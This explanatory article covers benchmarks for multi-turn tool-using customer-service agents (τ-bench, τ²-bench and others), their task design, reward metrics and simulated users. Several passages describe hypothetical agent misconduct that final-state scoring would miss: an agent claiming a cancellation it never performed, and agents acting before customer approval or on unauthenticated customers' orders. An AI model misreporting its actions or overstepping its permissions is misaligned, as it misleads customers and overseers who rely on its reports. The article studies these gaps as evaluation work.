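# Evaluating conversational agents that use tools over many turns: benchmarks, reward metrics and the limits of success scores

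## What these benchmarks measure and how one conversation is run

A tool-using conversational agent is a language model that talks with a person over many turns and, between its messages, calls software functions that read or change records. Companies use these agents largely for customer service, where they can cancel a flight, refund an order or correct an address. Researchers build benchmarks to estimate how often agents do this work correctly. Each benchmark has a mock company with a database and written rules, a set of customers with problems, and a program that runs the conversations and scores them.

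In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a design with a simulated user, a set of tools backed by a database, and a policy that the agent must follow. The τ stands for "tool-agent-user". They work at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. Later benchmarks have largely kept this design, and Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) still assume it in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. One of the examples in the τ-bench paper, about a plane ticket, is enough to introduce nearly all the vocabulary.

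### A customer wants to change a ticket

A *task* is one scenario, with a starting state of the database, an instruction for the customer and an annotation of the correct outcome. In this task the customer, mia_li_2017, wants to change her most recent reservation so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If that is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The instruction also describes her as "concise". A second language model, the *user simulator*, follows this instruction to play her.

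The *agent* is the language model under test, together with its prompt and the program that lets it send messages and call tools. A *tool* is a software function, such as get_reservation_details or cancel_reservation. The agent's prompt contains the airline's written rules, called the *policy*, and the current time, 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Two of these rules are that customers cannot change a basic economy flight and that they can cancel a basic economy booking freely only in the first 24 hours.

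The customer opens by asking for the change. The agent looks up reservation JK9O19 and finds a basic economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. on 14 May, 21 hours ago. So it refuses the change but offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The customer tells it to just cancel. The agent calls cancel_reservation, a *state-changing action* (a tool call that alters a record), and the reservation's status becomes "cancelled". A conversation ends when the user simulator sends a stop marker, and the benchmark's program then computes the *reward*, 1 for success or 0 for failure. One complete run of a task is a *trial*, and the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results is its *trajectory*.

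The example is harder than it looks. The full airline policy, which Yao and colleagues print in an appendix, forbids the requested change on any ticket, because changes must keep the same origin and destination. It also requires the agent to ask why the customer is cancelling, which the abbreviated conversation omits. The cancellation tool does not check the 24-hour rule, so if the customer had written at 7 p.m. instead of 3 p.m., the same call would still have gone through. It would have broken the policy unless she had travel insurance and was cancelling for a reason the insurance covered.

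Much of the difficulty in the airline tasks therefore comes from reading and applying the policy. Yao and colleagues tested this by deleting the policy from the prompt. The success rate of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. On a parallel set of retail tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of the model's retail successes needed little more than common sense about how shops work. Two sets of tasks built to the same design can evidently measure different skills.

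The agent and the user simulator each see only part of the information. The agent receives the policy, the list of tools, the customer's messages and the results of its own tool calls. It does not receive the annotated outcome or the customer's instruction, so it cannot know in advance that this customer would settle for a cancellation. The user simulator receives only its instruction and the agent's messages. If an agent wrote that it had cancelled the ticket without calling the tool, the simulated customer could not find out.

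The customer in this example also departs from her instruction to cancel and rebook by asking only for the cancellation. The printed excerpt stops there, so she may bring up the new flight later. If she never did, and the annotated outcome included a new booking, an agent that did exactly what she asked would get a reward of 0.

### The same conversation as a decision process

Yao and colleagues describe each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making decisions step by step with incomplete information. They write it as a tuple (S, A, O, T, R, U).

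- S is the set of states. A state is everything that holds at a given moment: the contents of the database, plus the customer's instruction and the conversation so far.
- A is the set of actions. At each step the agent either calls a tool or sends the customer a message.
- O is the set of observations, meaning what comes back to the agent: the output of the tool or the customer's next message.
- T is the transition function. It takes the current state and the agent's action and yields a new state and an observation.
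- R is the reward function, which maps a state to a number between 0 and 1. τ-bench uses only the two end points. Its program compares the final database with the correct one and looks for any required information in the agent's messages.
- U is the set of instructions for the simulated customers.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. That holds here because the state includes the conversation so far. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives only observations, never the state itself. When the customer first writes, the agent still needs the fare class and booking time, which are in the database, and the customer's second choice, which is in her instruction. It can get the booking details with a tool call and the second choice by sending her a message. Doing the task well depends largely on choosing which of these to do next. Yao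 and colleagues allowed at most 30 actions per trial.

The transition function covers both the database and the simulated customer. Database calls run as ordinary Python code, so the same call on the same records always gives the same result. But a language model samples the customer's replies, which can differ even when the agent sends the same message. A single trial is thus one of many possible conversations about the same problem, which is why Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed.

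In τ-bench, the state includes the database and the conversation but does not record when in the conversation the agent made each tool call. An agent that cancels a ticket and then asks for permission can end in the same state as an agent that asks first, and a reward that depends only on the final state is then the same for both. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success, and give the example of an agent that processes a return before the customer has confirmed it.

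The state in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a log of every action and message. In τ-bench the customer can only supply information, but in the telecom tasks that τ²-Bench adds, the customer has tools too, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. The paper calls this arrangement *dual control*.

### Recorded dialogues

Well before language models could call tools reliably, researchers were testing systems that book hotels and restaurants by conversation, mostly on recorded dialogues. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 written dialogues between pairs of crowd workers, one playing a tourist with a list of wishes and the other a clerk with access to a database. Annotators labelled the purpose of each turn, and the team set aside about 1,000 dialogues for testing. In a typical test, a system reads the recorded dialogue up to some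 point and produces the clerk's next reply. The evaluator then checks whether the replies met the tourist's goal and how closely their wording matched the human clerk's.

The tourist's next line is already recorded, so it may not fit what the system just wrote. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a customer wants Indian food, the system sensibly asks which area of town, and the recorded customer answers "Expensive would be great", because the human clerk had asked about price. Cheng and colleagues call this "policy mismatch", where "policy" means a strategy for choosing replies, not a company's rules. When they replaced the recording with a simulated customer that responds to what the system wrote, the same system's success rate rose from 85.4% to 91.0%. The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, because they trained the simulated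 customer on the same collection of dialogues, and an easy customer would also raise the score.

Rankings can also change, which matters more to someone choosing between systems. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared TRADE and SUMBT, two versions of the component that tracks what the customer has asked for. On recorded dialogues, TRADE was slightly more accurate, at 48.6% against 46.7%. They then put each into an otherwise identical system that held whole conversations with a simulated user. The system with TRADE completed 22.4% of its tasks, and the one with SUMBT completed 27.8%.

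### Single requests

The other line of testing came from research on tool use and involves no conversation. In a typical item from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, reproduced on Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page, the model must find the probability of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. It has one function available, calc_binomial_probability, and passes if it calls that function with n=20, k=5 and p=0.6. The question contains all the information the model needs, so it has nobody to consult. It also has no rules to apply, and its call changes no records.

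Single-turn function-calling tests measure a necessary skill, since an agent that gets a function's arguments wrong will fail at any larger task. But they no longer separate good models very well. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, while memory and decisions over long sequences remained open problems. By then the leaderboard also included multi-step tasks in which the state changes along the way.

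*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) compared the number of turns and tool calls in the two kinds of test at the time. An average item on the Berkeley leaderboard had 2 turns and 0.78 tool calls, while an average τ-bench task had 29.3 turns and 4.5 tool calls. ToolTalk, a benchmark that combines tools with recorded conversations, averaged 7.4 turns and 3.7 tool calls. So τ-bench stands out more for its number of turns than for its number of tool calls.

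### When the agent's own replies change what comes next

In one retail task from the τ-bench paper, the agent fails in a way that neither kind of earlier test could have produced. A customer wants to exchange a desk lamp of medium brightness for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter, and the shop stocks exactly one such lamp. The agent reads the inventory correctly but offers her both that lamp and another of medium brightness, and she picks the wrong one. The agent then does almost everything right. It warns her that she gets only one exchange per order, lists the details, waits for a yes and makes the tool call. The reward is still 0 because the exchange is for the wrong lamp.

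A single-request test would have included no offer, only a request that already named the lamp. In a recorded dialogue of any length, the customer's next line would have been the same with or without the bad offer. Lu and colleagues object that ToolTalk and a similar benchmark, API-Bank, replay predefined dialogues and so cannot assess an agent in the situations its own choices create.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split ordinary single-request problems into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance fell from about 90% to 65%. As a control, they gave the models all the pieces at once as a list, to separate the effect of the conversation from that of the rewording. The best runs got only a little worse, and most of the loss came from a wider gap between a model's best and worst runs on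 the same problem. Models tended to guess at the missing details, answer too early and then stick to that answer.

Those models date from early 2025, and few of the problems resembled customer service. The gap remained a year later. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% on school mathematics problems before special training. Training aimed at the problem then recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. *TurnWise* (2026) also treats multi-turn conversation as a separate ability that single-turn tests do not capture.

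Barres and colleagues gave agents the same telecom faults in two conditions. The agent either had all the tools itself or had to talk a customer through the steps on the customer's own phone. The average success rate was about 20 percentage points lower with the customer involved.

There is a good case for testing an agent in live conversation, but the result is still a single number, the share of trials that earned a reward of 1. An airline deciding whether to rely on an agent can learn from a 90% score how often the database ended up correct for a particular set of simulated customers. It can't learn from the score whether the failures would recur on the same few kinds of request, or whether some of the successes were cancellations that nobody had agreed to.

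## Building the environment, the policy and the tasks

A 90% success rate means different things depending on who the simulated customers are, what they want and what the software lets an agent do for them. People made most of these choices for τ-bench, while a program makes many of them for the telecom part of τ²-bench.

### The three stages of τ-bench

To build both the shop and the airline, Yao and colleagues first designed the database structure, tools and policy together by hand, as simplified versions of what a real company has. They aimed for the simplest design that would work, because simple parts are less likely to contradict each other, and they make the correct answer easier to annotate. For example, a shop customer can cancel or modify a pending order only once, and return or exchange a delivered order only once.

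| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that change records | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |

In the second stage, the team filled the databases. They wrote one example record, had GPT-4 write a program to generate more like it, and fixed the bugs by hand. The program for retail customers picks one of 30 first names, one of 30 surnames, one of 20 American cities with a matching zip code, and a few payment methods. It could produce 10,000 customers as easily as 500. But it draws nearly every field independently, so the records have none of the patterns or typing mistakes of a real customer database.

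Writing the tasks took the most care. An author drafted an instruction for the simulated customer, ran a GPT-4-turbo agent on it, read the trajectory and rewrote anything ambiguous, repeating this until the ambiguities seemed to be gone. To annotate the right answer, the author copied and corrected the agent's tool calls, which was easier than writing them from scratch. The team also ran every retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4-turbo, for a total of at least 4,600 conversations. They reread all the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved, because a task with no successes may be either very hard or wrong, and someone has to read it to tell.

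Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure introduces some bias, since they tuned the instructions on the behaviour of one model. An ambiguity that never caused GPT-4-turbo to fail could easily have remained in the instructions. The team later read 40 failed GPT-4o conversations and found that four had failed because of a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instruction.

### Only one correct final database

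Most of the rewriting was meant to ensure that the policy and the customer's wishes allow exactly one correct final database. A program can then score a conversation by comparing the agent's final database with the correct one, however the conversation went. If a task allows more than one correct final database, the program will fail some agents that did nothing wrong.

One of the retail customers, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, preferably full size with coloured (RGB) backlighting. The shop has no such keyboard in stock, but it does have two full-size clicky keyboards, one with no backlight for $269.16 and one with a white backlight for $244.91. A real customer could reasonably take either, so his instruction includes a fallback: if his first choice is unavailable, he would choose no backlight. Without that line, the simulated customer might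 pick different keyboards in different trials, and only one could match the annotation.

In another task, the shop's rules help determine the correct outcome. Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Because the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, she can't do both. She is instructed to prefer whichever saves more money. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the return is the only correct outcome. If someone edited a price in the database or relaxed the rule, the correct outcome could change even though the task's wording stayed the same.

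Requiring a single correct outcome excludes a lot of ordinary customer service. There is no single correct outcome when a customer is undecided or would be happy with any of three flights, or when a request calls for the agent's judgement. For instance, the airline policy says the agent "can" offer a travel certificate to some customers who complain about a cancelled flight and ask for compensation. The amount is fixed at $100 per passenger, but an agent could decline to offer the certificate without breaking the policy, and the database would then differ from the one left by an agent that offered it. A task writer has to treat "can" as "must" or avoid the case. The success rate on these benchmarks therefore covers only requests where the rules and the customer's stated wishes fully determine the answer.

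### Rules that the tools enforce

The tools reject certain calls, so an agent can break some of the written rules but not others. In the code that Yao and colleagues print for the retail exchange tool, the function runs several checks before changing anything. It checks that the order exists and has the status "delivered", that the items being exchanged are in that order, that each new item is in stock and is the same type of product, and that the payment method belongs to the customer who placed the order. If the customer pays with a gift card, it also checks the balance. When a check fails, the function returns an error message and leaves the database unchanged.

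The exchange tool does not check whether the customer agreed to the exchange. It also can't check whether the order belongs to the person in the conversation, because it receives the order number, the item numbers and a payment method but nothing that identifies the speaker. The policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer and refuse requests about anyone else's orders. An agent that skipped these steps could exchange a stranger's goods without the tool returning an error.

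| Rule | What happens if the agent ignores it |
|---|---|
| Retail: only delivered orders can be exchanged | The tool returns an error |
| Retail: the replacement must be the same type of product and in stock | The tool returns an error |
| Retail: one exchange per order, so collect all the items first | The first call succeeds and the second returns an error |
| Retail and airline: the customer must approve the details beforehand | The call succeeds |
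| Airline: basic economy flights cannot be changed | The call succeeds |
| Airline: most tickets can be cancelled only on certain grounds | The call succeeds |
| Airline: the number of free bags depends on membership and cabin | The tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters |

Yusuf Rossi's conversation illustrates the third rule in the table. He opens by mentioning "a couple of exchanges", because he wants to exchange a thermostat as well as a keyboard. The agent, running on GPT-4o, gets his approval for the keyboard and exchanges it first, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When he then asks about the thermostat, the agent finds the right model and gets his approval again, but the tool returns an error because the order no longer counts as delivered. The agent transfers him to a human, with a note that still gives the status as "delivered".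 The tool enforced the limit of one exchange, but it could not check at the first call whether the customer wanted to exchange a second item.

This division of labour affects what a benchmark measures. If a tool catches a breach, the error message gives the agent a chance to reconsider, but otherwise the breach goes straight into the records. Yao and colleagues defend leaving the baggage rule to the agent, arguing that real agents have similar freedom. That is fair, but a cautious airline could also build the 24-hour rule into its cancellation tool, which would turn some of the failures in the airline tasks into error messages. The airline score therefore measures how an agent performs with tools that leave such rules to it.

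### Removing the policy from the prompt

Deleting the policy from the prompt tests the tasks as much as the model. It reduced GPT-4o's performance far more on the airline tasks than on the retail ones. Yao and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model.

| Success rate | With the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5, airline | 10.8% | 9.6% |
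| GPT-4o, retail | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-3.5, retail | 20.0% | 14.5% |

Without the policy, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored nearly the same on the airline tasks, so almost all of GPT-4o's advantage there came from reading and applying the rules. GPT-3.5's score dropped very little when the policy was removed, because the model was too weak to use the rules in the first place. A small drop is evidence that tasks can be solved without the rules only when the model is reasonably capable.

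GPT-4o was capable enough, but its score in retail fell only slightly without the policy, which shows that reading the policy rarely changed the score there. This doesn't prove that common sense was all it needed, because some rules remained after the policy was deleted. The agent could still read the exchange tool's description, which states that an order can be returned or exchanged only once and that the agent must explain the details and get an explicit yes. The checks inside the tools also remained. In addition, an agent that stopped asking for approval would lose no reward as long as the final database was right.

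The models in this experiment are long out of date, but anyone building a new set of tasks can easily repeat it. If a strong model does about as well without the policy, the tasks are not testing whether it follows the policy. Later work also suggests that the τ-bench rules were fairly undemanding. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) describes the tasks as "not highly complex", with only one or two workflows in a typical policy document. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the τ²-bench tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act correctly. The refusal tasks probably depend most on the written rules, since common sense usually favours giving customers what they ask for.

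### Giving the customer tools

Dual control suits telephone support, where part of the problem is often on the customer's phone. In the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues gave the simulated customer 30 tools, 15 that read the state of a mock phone and 15 that change it. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and 6 of them make changes.

Suppose a customer travelling abroad has no mobile data. Roaming may be switched off on the phone, and the company may also not have enabled it on the line. Only the customer can change the phone's setting and only the agent can enable roaming on the line, so neither can solve the problem alone. The agent also can't see the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check and rely on the answer.

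Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In τ-bench, the customer was part of the environment, but here the agent and the customer are both players, each with a set of actions A_i and a set of observations O_i, where i is the agent or the customer. The state of the world combines the company's database and the phone's. Only one player acts at a time, by calling a tool or sending a message. The reward still depends only on whether the agent got the problem solved.

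A capable language model playing the customer might use its 30 phone tools to repair the phone without the agent's help, and the task would then no longer test the agent. The customer's prompt therefore permits a tool call only when the agent has asked for it, and only one at a time.

The order of construction also changed. A language model drafted a document describing the telecom company's business, then wrote the tools, a small database and tests for the code, and people corrected the code until it passed. They built the phone the same way. The company has only 4 customers, 9 lines and 5 plans. The tasks came next, and a language model wrote the policy only after that, using the tasks and their solutions. People then revised everything together.

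In τ-bench, the authors started with the policy and looked for requests that it would settle. The telecom policy is closer to a repair manual, with a check and a remedy for each fault in the tasks. Working through the manual while the customer carries out the steps is harder than interpreting an awkward rule. *PolicyGuide* notes that the customer's tools make the order of these steps especially visible.

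### Generating tasks from single faults

The telecom generator starts from *atomic subtasks*, each of which is one fault, such as airplane mode being on. A fault consists of three lists of function calls:

- Initialization functions create the fault. For this one, the call is set_airplane_mode(True).
- Solution functions repair it, here toggle_airplane_mode(). They must be tools that the agent or the customer actually has.
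- Assertion functions test the final state. An example is assert_service_status("connected"), which checks that the phone has service.

Mutually exclusive or alternative faults go into the same group. To make a composite task, the generator takes at most one fault from each group and joins the lists of calls for the chosen faults. If group i contains n_i faults and they can be chosen freely from each group, the number of combinations is the product of (n_i + 1) over all groups, where the extra 1 counts the option of taking nothing from that group. Three groups with two faults each would give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, including the one with no fault.

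Some combinations don't make sensible tasks. *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an independent guide to the benchmark's code, describes filters that exclude them, such as one requiring at least one mobile-data fault in any task about mobile data. Barres and colleagues defined 15 groups for three kinds of complaint: no service, faulty mobile data, and trouble sending picture messages. The complaints build on each other because mobile data needs service and picture messages need both. The result is 2,285 tasks.

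The agent cannot fix some of the faults. If the customer's SIM card is locked with a PIN, for example, the agent is expected to transfer the customer to a human. According to the same guide, 32 of the tasks end this way, and for these the program also checks that the agent made the transfer.

The τ²-bench paper prints one composite task in full. The customer, John Smith, reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for the past few hours. The generator has turned on airplane mode and unseated the SIM card, but he doesn't know about either fault. Before the task enters the benchmark, the generator tests it without a language model by opening a fresh copy of the environment, creating the faults, and applying the solution functions in order.

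| Step | Airplane mode | SIM card | Is service connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh environment | Off | Seated | Yes |
| After the initialization functions | On | Unseated | No |
| After toggle_airplane_mode() | Off | Unseated | No |
| After reseat_sim_card() | Off | Seated | Yes |

The task passes the check because the assertion holds at the end and the problem was not resolved until both repairs were done. Passing shows that a solution exists and that the tools can carry it out. Establishing this for τ-bench required an author and repeated trial conversations.

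In the printed conversation, the agent has John read out his phone's status and turn off airplane mode, which doesn't help. It then has him check and reseat the SIM card, and he reports full signal. An agent that started with the SIM card would have earned the same reward, because the telecom tasks require only that the assertions hold at the end, not that the whole database match an annotated one. This allows more than one correct outcome, but it also means that changes the assertions don't cover have no effect on the reward. If the agent had moved John to a different plan along the way, the phone would still have had service and the reward would still have been 1.

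From the 2,285 tasks, Barres and colleagues selected 114, balanced across types of complaint and numbers of faults. Of these, 29 are about service, 36 about mobile data and 49 about picture messages. Each task has between two and nine faults.

### Working alone, with a customer, or from a given plan

The telecom tasks specify every repair as a tool call, so it is easy to change who makes the calls. Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from the spring of 2025, in three settings. In the normal setting, the agent diagnosed the problem and guided the customer. In the "no-user" setting, the agent worked without a customer. It received a written ticket describing the problem and controlled all the tools, including the phone's. In the "oracle plan" setting, the agent got the full list of correct calls in advance but still had to talk the customer through the calls the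 customer had to make.

Success rates fell by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini when the agents had to guide a customer instead of working alone. Giving them the plan in advance raised success rates above the normal setting for both models, and by more for o4-mini. The first comparison estimates how much working through another person lowers an agent's success rate, and the second estimates the effect of having to find out what is wrong. A developer can use these results to decide whether to improve the agent's diagnosis, if it does much better with the plan, or the clarity of its instructions and the quality of its questions, if it improves mainly when working alone.

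The drops of 18 and 25 points reflect other differences besides communication. An agent working alone gets a ticket with the customer's name, phone number and condition for success, some of which it would otherwise have to ask for. It reads the exact output of the phone's tools instead of a customer's paraphrase. It also has no simulated customer to make mistakes, and reviewers found mistakes serious enough to prevent success in 3 of 50 telecom conversations. But it has to choose among 43 tools instead of 13.

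On tasks that needed few actions, the success rate was 30 to 40 percentage points higher without the customer, but on longer tasks the difference was less than 20 points. With a customer, both models' success rates were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Both models also struggled with those tasks without a customer, so their success rates had less room to fall when one was added.

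Barres and colleagues also rewrote the manual as a more explicit workflow for each type of problem. The new version helped slightly in the normal and no-user settings but hurt both models when they already had the plan, possibly because they then had to reconcile two sets of directions.

Some of the loss may come from agents confusing their own tools with the user's. For its telecom runs, *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), a report on a new model, added a line to the prompt that appears three times and tells the agent to guide the user and not perform the user's actions itself. Scores with that prompt are not strictly comparable with scores without it.

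The size of the gap in 2025 is weak evidence about current models. Stanford AIMS Lab's database of benchmark results now marks *tau2-bench* as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The three settings remain useful for any new domain where the customer has to do some of the work.

### Writing tasks by hand or generating them

Yao and colleagues describe their choice as trading quantity for quality, with a small set of careful tasks and many trials of each. Hand-written customers can have motives and conditions that combining faults would not produce. One such customer, Mei Davis, wants to know how much she would save with either option before she chooses, and her instruction adds that she is in debt and sad. But there are only 50 airline tasks, so each counts for two percentage points, and they can't cover many of the ways in which rules about cabins, memberships,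 insurance and payment interact.

The telecom generator covers combinations of faults very well, but only faults that someone has put into it. It cannot produce a billing dispute unless a person first writes the functions for one. Its hardest tasks are also somewhat artificial, since six of the 114 have nine faults at once, which is probably rare in real phones. The number of faults controls difficulty and does not reflect how often customers have such problems. Barres and colleagues note that adding a new domain still depends heavily on human experts.

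Writing tasks and making sure they are correct costs more than running the conversations, and the work has to be repeated whenever the old tasks become too easy for agents. With GPT-4.1 playing both roles, one conversation in τ²-bench cost about 14.5 cents and one pass through all three domains about $40, so a single pass through all 2,285 telecom tasks would cost roughly $330. *AutoGym* (2026) still describes manual construction as the dominant approach and says it set the standard for realism, but criticises the resulting tasks as fixed, expensive to extend and eventually too easy. Harbor's *tau3-bench* page, which covers the successor to τ²-bench, lists 375 tasks in four domains.

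Combining whole domains is one way to get more out of the manual work. In *T1-BENCH*, Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built 11 separate services, such as flights, hotels and restaurants, and combined them into 14 further settings in which one customer needs several services. They took the data on cities and attractions from Wikipedia, had people check it, and generated most of the rest.

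Other projects use language models to write the tasks. In *E-Bench* (2026), a model inspects a database, makes some changes to it and then writes a request that would have led to those changes. The recorded difference between the original and changed databases is the answer key. The changes are known to be possible because the model has made them, but the request may not lead to those changes and no others, as it must if the task is to have a single correct outcome. *E-Bench* tests this by giving the request to three strong models and keeping the task only if at least two of them reproduce the changes. This removes many ambiguous requests, but it also removes clear requests that are too hard for two of the three models.

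*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) addresses this problem by giving hints to the model that checks each task. Its generator starts with a sequence of tool calls and writes an initial database and a customer to fit them. A second model then attempts the task, given the correct calls in shuffled order and with some arguments missing. A task can pass this check even if the model could not have solved it unaided. The generator then rewrites the task to make it harder but keeps the same correct calls, so the answer key stays valid as long as the new wording still leads to those calls.

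## Simulating the user

An agent learns what a customer wants only from the customer's messages. In τ-bench and τ²-bench, a language model writes those messages, and it can leave out a condition, reveal too much or end the conversation too soon. Any of these mistakes can change the reward even if the agent is no better or worse.

### What the customer knows and when the conversation ends

Barres and colleagues prompt the simulated customers in τ²-bench with general guidelines and a scenario for the particular task. The scenario lists the reason for the call, what the customer knows and doesn't know, and how to respond at certain points.

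Ivan Hernandez, for example, wants to know when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If he can't cancel just that item, he wants to cancel the whole order and get the refund on a gift card. If that is impossible too, he doesn't want to cancel anything. He knows his name, user ID and zip code, but he doesn't remember his email address.

The guidelines tell the model to reveal such details gradually, as the agent asks for them, and to treat anything not in the scenario as unknown, so Ivan can't invent an email address to pass the identity check. If he opened with his whole list of conditions, the agent would have much less to find out, and the task would be close to a single request. If he forgot the last condition, he might accept a refund to a credit card. The agent would then get a reward of 0 for cancelling an order he was supposed to keep.

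The simulator also determines when the conversation ends. It writes one marker when its goal is achieved, another when the agent has transferred it to someone else, and a third when the scenario gives too little information to continue. It has no marker for a customer who loses interest and leaves. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticizes τ-bench on this point because its simulated customers cannot give up their goals. It also compared simulated customers with real purchase records and found that the distortion was concentrated among people who did not actually buy.

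### Fixed messages, simulated replies and phone tools

An evaluator could replay a real customer's messages word for word instead of simulating the user, but, like the recorded hotel and restaurant dialogues, they would not include an answer if the agent asked something new. A simulator can answer new questions, though sometimes wrongly.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares exact replay with a simulated user and sets conditions for relying on the simulation. The simulator must express everything the original customer wanted and add nothing, it must stay in character, and repeated runs with an unchanged agent should give roughly the same scores. Even if people prefer a simulated conversation because it seems more natural, it is invalid if the simulator supplied information that the original customer never gave.

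To test coding agents, *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) fixes the user's opening message for each problem, which reduces variation between runs, and has a language model write the later replies. The same model checks each draft for invented facts and broken rules, and rewrites it if necessary before the agent sees it. For example, it checks for claims that the user has run code, because the simulated user cannot run any.

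In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the phone tools also constrain the user simulator, which can check the phone's actual state before it answers. In the airline tasks, the simulator has only the scenario and the conversation. But the phone tools only supply facts about the phone, and the simulator's model still determines how it reports them and when it stops.

### Mistakes in 200 reviewed conversations

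Barres and colleagues checked their simulator by hand. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and two annotators reviewed each conversation for breaches of the guidelines or the scenario, misuse of the customer's tools, and unnatural or inconsistent replies. They counted an error as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
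| Conversations reviewed | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Critical errors | 13 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |
| Harmless errors | 34 (34%) | 14 (28%) | 5 (10%) |
| All errors | 47 (47%) | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |

The caption to these results wrongly states that telecom had no critical errors. The counts include three.

In most of the critical errors in retail, the simulated customer ended the conversation too early or left out a condition. In one conversation, the agent asked the customer to confirm a change to an order. The customer confirmed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the change. In an airline conversation, the customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but agreed to look for other flights instead. In all eight telecom errors, the customer declared itself transferred before the agent had called the transfer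 tool. This is harmless unless the task requires a transfer.

Critical errors push the measured success rate down. If 13% of airline conversations are impossible to complete, even a perfect agent can score only about 87%. (Stopping early can occasionally help an agent too, by ending the conversation before it makes a wrong change.)

Barres and colleagues credit the phone tools for the lower error rate in telecom. That is plausible, but the telecom scenarios also contain fewer conditions to forget than Ivan's, and nobody has yet run the retail tasks with customer tools to separate the two explanations. Retail and telecom also differ by only three conversations with critical errors, which could easily be chance.

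### Easy and hard customers

A τ²-bench scenario can include a *persona*, a short description of the customer. The "easy" persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient, handles ordinary phone settings well and reports every step in detail. The "hard" persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, interrupts with anxious questions and worries that rebooting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. Barres and colleagues randomly assigned each telecom task the easy persona, the hard persona or no persona.

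Agents tended to do better with the easy customer than with the hard one. But their success rate with no persona was about the same as with the hard persona or lower, so leaving out the persona evidently does not produce an average customer. One possible reason is that the easy persona's habit of confirming each step helps the agent, and a customer without a persona isn't told to do so.

These comparisons are rough because each persona had different tasks. With only about 38 tasks each, one persona could easily have received harder faults than another. Running every task with all three personas would remove this problem but require three times as many runs.

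### Keeping to the instructions

Evaluators can judge a simulator on whether it follows its scenario, including making the requests it specifies, and on whether it writes like a real customer. A simulator can do very well on one of these criteria and fail the other.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured only whether simulators follow their instructions. Seven models played the customer in the same 375 airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria for the customer's conduct, each based on a passage in the customer's prompt. GPT-5.6-Sol checked the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer.

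Their User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the customer met every criterion. If f_i is 1 when the customer in conversation i passes all its criteria and 0 otherwise, then for N conversations

UFS = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_N) / N.

This is a strict standard. With an average of 5.7 criteria per task, a simulator with an independent 97% chance of meeting each criterion would score only about 0.84.

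| Model playing the customer | Cost per conversation | Agent's mean reward | User Fidelity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6¢ | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 31B | 1.8¢ | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4¢ | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Gemma 26B | 1.5¢ | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.6¢ | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 2.5¢ | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.4¢ | 0.644 | 0.599 |

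The same agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which simulator played the customer. About half of that range is due to GPT-5.4 mini, which produced the lowest mean. With the other six simulators, the agent's mean reward was between 0.720 and 0.796. Each simulator played each task only once, so some of the remaining differences are noise.

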